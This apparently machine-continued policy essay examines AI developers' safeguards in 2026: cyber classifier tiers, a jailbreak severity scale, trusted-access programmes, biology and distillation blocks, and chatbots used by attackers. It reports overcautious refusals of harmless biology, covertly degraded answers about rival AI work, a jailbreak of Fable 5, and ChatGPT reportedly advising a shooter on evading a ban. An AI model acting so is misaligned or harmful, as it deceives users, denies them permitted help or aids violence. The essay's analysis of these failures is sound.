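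The capabilities have kept growing. In October, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research model had built working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. For Chrome, it combined four flaws to get past several layers of protection. Anthropic reported the flaws to the software makers before publishing the results. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that the results come from Anthropic itself and that there is no evidence that anyone has independently replicated them.

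### Uplift moved more than severity or misuse

How severe a cyberattack could be changed little between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, hospitals and power grids already depended on vulnerable software, and OpenAI's framework described one person breaking into military or industrial systems as a possible catastrophe.

Observed misuse is a more plausible explanation, since the espionage campaign came before the new safeguards. But developers put the strictest safeguards on models that almost nobody had misused. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covered cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, only one case in it involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. The safeguards may explain why there were so few cases, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish. Even so, Anthropic built Fable 5's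 safeguards before the public could use the model, so they cannot have been a response to its misuse.

Uplift changed the most, as models went in about a year from occasionally finding a new flaw to combining several unknown flaws into a working attack. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and a developer still has to judge how much better attackers would do with it. The gap between capability and uplift is wide in biology, because a novice has to carry out the model's advice by hand. It is narrower in cyber, where a model that can run an attack by itself makes most of its skill available to whoever sets the goal. Success on a practice network still doesn't guarantee success against real defenders, but cyber capability tests come much closer to measuring uplift than a written biology exam does.

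Earlier misuse probably made developers take the danger more seriously, but OpenAI's stated reason for each change was that a model had reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold. Anthropic's rules for individual requests also take uplift into account.

### Anthropic's four groups of cyber request

In July 2026, Anthropic published the scheme it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to follow. The scheme sorts requests by how much they would help attackers compared with defenders. In each example below, the person asking has an innocent purpose.

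| Group | What it includes | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage, theft of data, hiding from security software | A teacher asks for working ransomware to show a class | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | A firm that a bank has hired to test its defences asks for help getting past the login page | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
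| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | A small company asks which of its servers are visible from the internet | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, studying logs, education | A student asks what caused a famous security failure | Allow |

Some prohibited techniques are also dual-use. For example, defenders regularly test whether an intruder could hide from their security software. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because the techniques are common in real attacks and could do great harm. High-risk dual-use requests are part of security professionals' daily work. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the conversation.

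When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The published groups don't always match what users experience. Anthropic counts taking malware apart to study it as a benign use, but the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page about its trusted-access scheme, warns ordinary users that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Defenders may therefore need special access to do work that Anthropic regards as harmless.

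### An adjustable safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that each request is harmful. Lowering the threshold for blocking from 50% to 10% would catch more harmful requests that look fairly innocent, but it would also block many harmless ones that look a little suspicious. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin without changing which uses it wants to prevent.

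The company made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary may only get an answer to a request that was probably harmless.

An episode in June showed how hard such cases are to judge. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals but could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

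Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers had only reached into the safety margin. Less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the new classifier barely hinders attackers while making the model less useful to ordinary programmers. It did, however, help restore a service that users had lost completely.

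At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. That figure covers every protected subject, including biology, and security researchers probably triggered them far more often. SC Media reported public complaints that Fable 5 refused harmless security work. It also quoted Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who called the protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" because attackers with time and money would keep looking for another way in.

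The launch tests only partly address Maor's point. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests and tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model never complied. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop casual misuse, but an attacker who develops a new technique over many messages would be a harder test.

### Grading a jailbreak

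The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and developers and governments had no common way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score four properties:

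- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill he needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily he could find or obtain it.

Assessors add the scores to get a level. They can raise the level afterwards but cannot lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak exposes a serious unknown flaw in common software or nobody can fix it soon. If the capability gain is zero, the result is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

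Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A public prompt that switches off the safeguards for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an attack example found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

Anthropic also shows how a rating can change with time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

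This works for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less well for tracking total danger. If several companies release models with the same new ability, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low because attackers could use the others, even though attackers as a group have gained a lot. OpenAI avoids this problem in its framework by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. Adding the scores also means that a jailbreak that offers attackers little can still get a fairly high rating if it is broad, easy to use and public. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

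### Easing the rule for source code

In its July scheme, Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. About three weeks later, it relaxed this rule for Claude Opus 5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies usually distribute.

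The distinction between source code and binaries roughly separates defenders from attackers. A company protecting its own program has the source code, while an outsider attacking a commercial program often has only the binary. Anthropic says that people search binaries more often for offence than for defence. The distinction works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read the code as easily as defenders can.

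Anthropic had some reason to accept that risk. Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind it at exploiting them, and the safeguards still block exploit writing and penetration testing. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

In September, Anthropic extended the permission to Fable 5.1, a stronger model, but kept a wider safety margin on it than on Opus 5 because of its greater cyber abilities. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer mistaken cyber blocks than before. Some of that reduction probably comes from allowing more requests rather than from better classification.

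### Trusted access

A classifier has to infer a user's purpose from what they write. With trusted access, the developer checks who the user is beforehand, which works better for dual-use requests. If two people send the same request, only the one with a verified job testing a bank's network gets help.

Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its wider programme for security professionals in October 2026 and created three tiers of access. To test the tiers, it had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results for users without special access and for the two lower tiers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds the result without safeguards, which represents the top tier.

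| Access | Who can apply | Extra work allowed | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No application needed | None | 0% |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | 8% |
| Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 68% |
| Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | 67.6% |

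The safeguards clearly separate the tiers. The test gives little information about how well the blocks would hold against someone trying to get round them. It shows that a Red Team user gets almost the full ability of the unguarded model for this kind of operation, so vetting and account security have to provide most of the protection that the classifiers no longer provide.

Anthropic therefore requires Red Team applicants to have background checks, organisation-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. It normally keeps their data to check for misuse. Every tier still prohibits extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data.

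OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the programme's Blue tier offers general models adjusted for defensive work, and its Red tier offers models trained specially to find and exploit flaws.

Anthropic and OpenAI at first differed on who should have access. In April 2026, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a small group, OpenAI opened its programme to vetted agencies at every level of American government. Sasha Baker, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said that defence should not be reserved for the "Fortune 50" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). By autumn the two companies' policies had become more similar. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest abilities to a few testers, and Anthropic expected many ordinary companies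 to qualify for its Defense tier.

A wider programme gives more defenders a chance to fix their systems, but it also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal or abuse. Even limited access can apparently be useful. Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. The count comes from a survey of some partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Finding flaws also doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes them.

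### Who cannot get access

Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, even if they are as skilled as the staff of a large testing firm. For Red Team Access, the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires a small firm without recognised accreditation to have been registered for at least a year and to employ at least two certified testers. These requirements make it harder for criminals to set up a fake company, but they also exclude real companies in their first months. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but by December high demand was causing longer waits.

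Anthropic may also reject applicants for reasons beyond their control. It considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates and whether someone could force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every organisation for the top tier together with the US government, so a foreign electricity company's access to the best testing tools may depend on US officials.

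A small hospital or water company may meet every requirement and still have nobody who knows how to use the model. Anthropic has started giving such organisations the model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run Mythos 5 in the background and show the customer only a warning or a proposed fix. The customer can't instruct the model to write an exploit, so the developer can offer the service much more widely. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. The training and support may matter as much as the access, because someone still has to check each fix and install it without shutting down those services.

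## Claude Fable 5: how wide to draw a protected domain

Anthropic guarded several areas, including cybersecurity, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model also passes some requests about biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Distillation means training a new AI model on another model's answers so that it gains some of the same abilities. Anthropic also had to decide how much of each area to guard. In biology, it first covered almost the whole subject, then changed the boundary two months later.

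### How fallback works

Fable 5's classifiers check every request. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that they also check the files, web results and stored memories the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. In Anthropic's own apps, the user can switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback to the weaker model, but the flagged request stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifiers again. Programmers who build Fable 5 into their own software have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request gets no answer. By October, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology and chemistry.

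Fallback makes a wide protected domain easier to accept, because users whom the classifier flags by mistake still get an answer, though from a weaker model. But it prevents misuse only if the weaker model is much less useful to an attacker or has strong safeguards of its own. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored 79.1%. If Anthropic used Opus 5.5 as the fallback for this kind of work, Opus 5.5's own classifiers would have to provide most of the protection.

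### Why Anthropic first blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards blocked a narrow class of questions about biological weapons, mainly to stop novices. When the company launched Fable 5, it wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else".

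Two of the five criteria, severity and irreversibility, were unchanged from 2025. Anthropic had raised its estimate of uplift and now counted trained scientists as well as novices among potential attackers. It cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show how closely dangerous work can resemble ordinary research. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner could ask for help with the same step in the same words. A poisoner with a good cover story would get past a safeguard that looks for signs of bad intent. Blocking the whole subject would probably stop him, because his purpose is easier to hide than his topic.

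The public evidence for higher uplift is modest compared with how much the block covers. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. But Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest trait to predict in that setting, and an attacker would need far more than a correct prediction to make a weapon. In September, Anthropic judged that even the more capable Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher weapons threshold in its policy. So the company had widened the block as a precaution, before a model reached that threshold.

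Complaints began at launch. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions, including those about biological and chemical research. Anthropic had expected frustration but said it accepted the mistaken blocks because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

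### What the August revision changed

In early August, Anthropic narrowed the protected domain for biology. Its staff rewrote the document that defines what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then wrote new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

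| Kind of request | At launch in June | After the August revision |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, learning biology | A weaker model answered almost all | Fable 5 answers far more |
| Clinical tasks for health professionals | A weaker model answered almost all | Fable 5 answers more |
| Virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design | A weaker model answered almost all | A weaker model still answers a large fraction |

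Some requests will fall on both sides of the new line. For example, a doctor treating a poisoned patient has a clinical question that is also about toxicology.

Anthropic reports that the revision reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. If that figure covers all biology requests, and people kept asking the same kinds of question, then in August Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the classifier had diverted in June.

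In September, Anthropic described the 85% reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The total reduction would then be smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 diverted requests were elementary and 30 were professional. An 85% cut would leave about 10 of the elementary requests. With the 30 professional ones, about 40 would still be diverted, a total reduction of about 60%. Neither description gives the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier catches, which readers would need to judge whether the narrower protected domain is as safe.

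The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* presents the revision as a careful bet between access and catastrophe. Most of the questions that Anthropic unblocked carried little risk, since explaining a blood test doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The harder choice is about the professional research that Anthropic kept blocking.

Those professional blocks don't appear in Anthropic's error rate, because Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on something outside the company's defined scope. If a chemist working on a new painkiller asks for help designing a molecule and the request goes to Opus 5, the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended, even though the chemist is harmless. A developer can therefore get a low false-positive rate partly by defining the blocked area broadly.

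How widely a protected domain is drawn affects what users pay. Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything, including those about biology and distillation. A chemist whose legitimate request is blocked this way pays the same charge as an attacker testing the safeguards. Anthropic charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks, and says these categories have its lowest false-positive rates.

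### Who bears the cost of a wide border

Anthropic says holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Biologists would have been without the model's biological abilities during that time either way. Launching with a wide border gave everyone else the model sooner and let biologists use it for their other work. Biologists were worse off only compared with an immediate launch with a narrow border, which Anthropic considered too risky.

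Biologists lose more if the border stays wide after a better classifier could have been ready. Once most customers are satisfied, a developer has less commercial reason to finish the work for the rest. Anthropic took two months to fix the problem for most everyday questions. For professional research, it worked with the US government on a trusted-access scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. By September, the program had enrolled its first participants, and only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, but still had to pass vetting.

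Scientists without access may be missing a lot. Anthropic had two outside organisations test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs were viable binders, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Finding a protein that binds strongly is the first step in developing many common kinds of drug. If a safeguard delays a useful drug, it harms patients as well as biologists, and the lives lost to the delay count against the lives the safeguard might save.

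Anthropic also does some biology itself, which complicates its position. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reported that the company had built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and had earlier bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic's own scientists have used Mythos 5 to design proteins, so the company decides which outsiders get abilities that its staff already have. There is no evidence that it drew the domain's border to help its own research. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and the company says it is focusing on needs that the drug industry would not address. Anthropic also wants to sell its models to biologists, so blocking them costs it business.

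Drawing a protected domain more narrowly takes more work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. It also requires knowledge that may not exist yet, because a developer that wants to allow most of virology has to know which parts would really help an attacker, and uplift trials so far have mostly tested novices. The findings would be sensitive too, since a detailed public list of blocked tasks would reveal some of the weapons that worry Anthropic most.

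A wide protected domain was practical in June because Anthropic could define it without knowing which biology questions are dangerous. But if the company narrows the domain only when it has good evidence, and nobody runs the studies, professional biology could stay blocked indefinitely. Trusted access can avoid this problem, because checking a scientist's employer doesn't require that knowledge either.

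### Distillation: a safety risk or a commercial one?

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model, doesn't directly kill anyone, so it fails the severity criterion if only direct harm counts. Anthropic calls it a safety risk because people can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. It says distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. When it launched Fable 5, the company said it had found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries.

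Like stolen weights, a distilled copy runs without Anthropic's classifiers, although it only approximates the original. The harm is also hard to reverse, because once someone publishes a model for download, nobody can recall every copy. On this view, distillation bypasses all the other safeguards at once, which is a good reason to guard against it even though it isn't a kind of weapon.

But a distiller can only copy what the model writes. If Fable 5's biology and cyber classifiers work, its answers contain little of the most dangerous material, so the copy would mainly gain general skill in reasoning and programming. That skill could still matter, because someone could train the copy further on dangerous material from elsewhere. The uplift from the copied skill would then be even harder to measure than the uplift from a chatbot's advice.

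The guard also protects Anthropic's commercial property. Without it, a rival could get some of the benefit of Anthropic's expensive training by paying only for the model's answers. Safety gives Anthropic little reason to refuse a rival that would put equally strong safeguards on its copy, but Anthropic would still have a strong commercial reason to refuse. Anthropic has trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it has announced no equivalent for distillation. That is consistent with a commercial motive, although Anthropic could fairly answer that it can't control what happens to a copy afterwards.

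Critics have complained most about a related restriction, which limits Fable 5's help with a narrow set of tasks in building leading AI models, such as designing AI chips and the systems that train a model across many machines. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that at launch the model gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Users got a notice when a classifier flagged distillation or biology, but Anthropic concealed its interventions against rival model development. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* called this "counter-competition surveillance".

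Anthropic first defended the restriction, saying that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". It then told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard may make it harder for a determined rival to test, but it is unfair to everyone else. An engineer who gets a poor answer without a notice can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic limited the answer, so she has no reason to try another model or report the error.

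The distillation guard serves both purposes. The safety reason would justify some protection even if Anthropic had no competitors, because an unguarded copy of a very capable model could help attackers whom the original refuses to help. That reason supports measures against mass extraction much better than it supports stopping a university group from training a small, harmless model on a few thousand answers. In September, Anthropic blocked a common distillation technique by restricting how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. It exempted existing accounts for now to avoid disrupting customers' software, and it expects the full change to affect few customers. This measure targets a technique instead of a subject, so it creates much less of the border problem that Anthropic has in biology.

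## Guns and explosives: common weapons with lighter safeguards

Terrorists use guns and ordinary bombs far more often than germs or nerve agents, but developers mostly rely on usage rules and trained refusals to keep models from helping with guns and bombs. By contrast, Fable 5's classifiers may divert a chemist's request for help designing a painkiller. Several attackers are known to have consulted chatbots beforehand, so developers have had warnings of the risk.

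### Attacks and deaths by weapon

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers compile largely from news reports, records the weapon used in each attack. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a study that used it to examine 2,817 attacks in the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand from 2002 to 2016. Attackers used explosives in 49% of these attacks, arson in 36%, firearms in 9.2% and vehicles in 5.4%. But firearms caused 566 of the 1,031 deaths, or about 55%. Explosives and arson together accounted for about 2,400 attacks and at most 465 deaths, so at least four in five of those attacks killed nobody.

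Arson is less prominent elsewhere. *The Geography of Terror*, which analyses the same database by region and leaves out failed attacks, found that attackers used explosives or firearms 90% of the time.

These figures depend on what the researchers count. The Western study starts just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with aircraft. Adding those deaths would cut the firearms share from 55% to about 14%. Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023) explains that the database also leaves out most American school shootings because they have no political motive. The data series in that article ends in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show whether chatbots have changed anything.

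### Three attackers and what they asked

On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. The blast slightly injured seven people and caused almost no damage to the hotel, according to the Associated Press's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Police found that the soldier had asked ChatGPT how to obtain and use explosive materials, and what the law allowed him to buy.

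For *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter put the soldier's 22 questions to ChatGPT again. It answered 21 of them in depth, in less than eight minutes altogether, and refused one. The retest doesn't establish exactly what the soldier read, but OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had given him public information. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, agreed that the soldier could have found it elsewhere. ChatGPT probably saved him some searching, but there is little sign that it enabled an attack he couldn't have carried out without it. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, still thought a model should refuse such questions. If OpenAI intended ChatGPT to refuse them, its safeguard failed even if the answers made no difference to the attack.

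The second case is a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people on 17 April 2025. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty, and WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that his trial is set to start in June 2027. Prosecutors released chat logs in which he asked ChatGPT about the lethality of ammunition, the busiest time at the student union, which prisons hold school shooters, and whether three victims would attract media attention. WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named the busiest hours and explained a basic control on his gun three minutes before the first shot.

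Florida's attorney general called this "significant advice" and opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role* reports that the company said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources. A student could see for himself when the union was full. The answer about the gun may have mattered more if he didn't know how to operate it and had only minutes to find out, but a manual would have told him the same thing.

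The third attacker had much more contact with the chatbot. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home and six people at a secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for discussing violence. She opened a second one, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

OpenAI has not published the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) relies on material its reporter reviewed and on three unnamed sources. According to the article, she discussed firearms and homemade explosives for months, had ChatGPT write stories about mass killings, and asked on the day of the attack when school shootings usually happen. ChatGPT reportedly refused some requests but complied when she tried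 again, and advised her on avoiding another ban. Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts* describes further exchanges in which ChatGPT gave practical answers to ordinary-looking questions about gun parts.

The sources told Mother Jones that she used some of the tactics she had discussed with ChatGPT. That suggests ChatGPT had some influence on how she carried out the attack, but not that she would have failed without it. *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (Jones and Acharya, 2026) reports that police had removed guns from her home and then returned them, and that she had a history of mental health problems.

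A chatbot might also affect whether someone attacks at all. Specialists in assessing threats of violence told Mother Jones that conversations with chatbots appeared to have accelerated violent thinking in several troubled users. Counterfactual uplift doesn't capture this effect because it measures the success of people who already intend to attack, and encouragement would increase the number of such people. Tumbler Ridge families make a similar claim, which OpenAI denies, in more than three dozen lawsuits. In November 2026, the company asked the judge to dismiss the suits on free-speech grounds and to keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If the records stay sealed, outsiders will have little chance of determining whether the families' claim is true.

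### Why these weapons rank low

A gun or a bomb can harm only the people within range. The 2,817 Western attacks killed an average of less than one person for every two attacks. Even the worst attacks, such as the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, fall well short of the thousands of casualties that OpenAI requires for a Tracked Category. The Preparedness Framework therefore excludes guns and explosives on severity alone.

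Guns and explosives are more likely to meet the lower threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths. The Oklahoma City bombing would have easily exceeded it. But the framework's risk categories include CBRN weapons and no separate category for guns or conventional explosives, so OpenAI can't be choosing its categories by number of deaths alone.

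Deaths from a shooting or bombing are as permanent as deaths from a disease, but the attack ends once police stop the gunman or the bomb explodes. The harm doesn't keep spreading as a disease can, so a developer can learn from one attack before the next.

The uplift from chatbots also looks small. People could find instructions for using guns and making explosives in books and on websites long before chatbots, and in many countries they can legally buy a gun. Most of the help a chatbot could give is therefore not net new under OpenAI's criteria. A chatbot can still gather scattered facts faster than a search engine and answer follow-up questions, which could matter to someone who is impatient or confused.

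The number of potential attackers is the only criterion that clearly favours stronger safeguards. Far more people could attempt a shooting than could try to make a pathogen, because a shooting requires no laboratory and little training.

### Requests with the purpose left out

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, faced the problem of separating harmful requests from legitimate ones when it designed a test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of using requests that are harmful because of the information they seek, whatever purpose the user states. Two specialists rated each request on whether it made technical sense, how much harm it could do beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance.

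The question "How do I get a gun to shoot a crowd?" fails the last check. Without the stated purpose, it becomes "How do I get a gun?", which a hunter or sports shooter might ask, and the answer requires the same information. A classifier can block the first version but has no good reason to block the second, so a person planning an attack can avoid the block by leaving out the purpose.

Harmful requests about explosives are easier to separate from legitimate ones than those about guns, but harder than those about pathogens. FAR.AI's expert-reviewed set has 36 requests in each of five domains, including explosives. The specialists partly disagreed about which chemistry and explosives requests were technically sound and harmful, although in most cases both gave at least a medium rating. A quarry engineer may need some of the same facts as a bomber, and Timm and colleagues suggest that chemistry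 and explosives overlap more with education, industry and safety work.

When the testers asked directly, every model refused almost every chemistry and explosives request, though some models were much easier to jailbreak than others. Trained refusals therefore seem to handle direct technical questions about bombs fairly well. But FAR.AI's test deliberately left out questions with an obvious innocent use, and the Las Vegas attacker asked several of those, so a model could refuse everything in the test and still answer most of his questions.

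Blocking the whole subject of guns and explosives, as Anthropic did with biology in June 2026, would remove the need to guess why someone is asking. It would also block questions from hunters, police officers, novelists, historians and people who want to store a gun safely. The benefit would be small because people can find the same answers with a web search.

### Watching accounts and calling the police

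Someone who reads a user's conversations over several weeks has more evidence than a safeguard that judges a single request. In the Florida logs, a question about the busiest time at the student union is ordinary on its own, and so is one about where school shooters serve their sentences. They look much more worrying alongside questions about ammunition and media coverage of victims, although a crime novelist could ask all of them.

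The pattern is easy to see after the attack. The Las Vegas sheriff doubted that the soldier's queries could have raised any flags in advance. In a Florida lawsuit, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument is stronger when a user has asked a few factual questions than when the user has talked about violence for months.

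OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account eight months before the shooting, and the company banned it. Some employees on its safety team had urged it to contact the police, but OpenAI decided that it had not seen "credible or imminent planning". Its test for contacting the police at the time gave too little weight to users who talk about violence without naming a target, a method and a date.

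OpenAI has since loosened its test for referring accounts to police. In a letter on 26 February 2026, it told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account if it found it now (Global News, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, mental health and behavioural specialists now help review difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning banned users. The next month, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

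A lower threshold catches more attackers but also sends police to more innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A monitor that flags 90% of the planners and only one in 10,000 of everyone else would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Human reviewers would have to remove nearly all the false flags before anyone called the police, and a mistake could send armed officers to the home of someone writing a thriller.

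Referral to the police is still the only one of these measures that can lead to guns being taken away. A ban only cuts off access to the chatbot, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker soon regained it. Police can visit a home, talk to the family and, where the law allows, remove weapons. They had already done some of this in her case, so a referral might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given them a reason to look again.

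### If small uplift meets many attacks

A serious objection to the low ranking is that a small uplift to a common kind of attack could cause more expected deaths than a larger uplift to a very rare one.

The Western figures come to about 69 deaths a year. If chatbots raised that number by a tenth, they would add about 7 deaths a year. For a biological weapon that would kill a million people, AI would add the same number of expected deaths by raising the yearly chance of its use by 7 in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody can show that AI would add more expected deaths through biological weapons than through guns and explosives. The total for guns would also be higher if it included ordinary murders, which the terrorism database leaves out.

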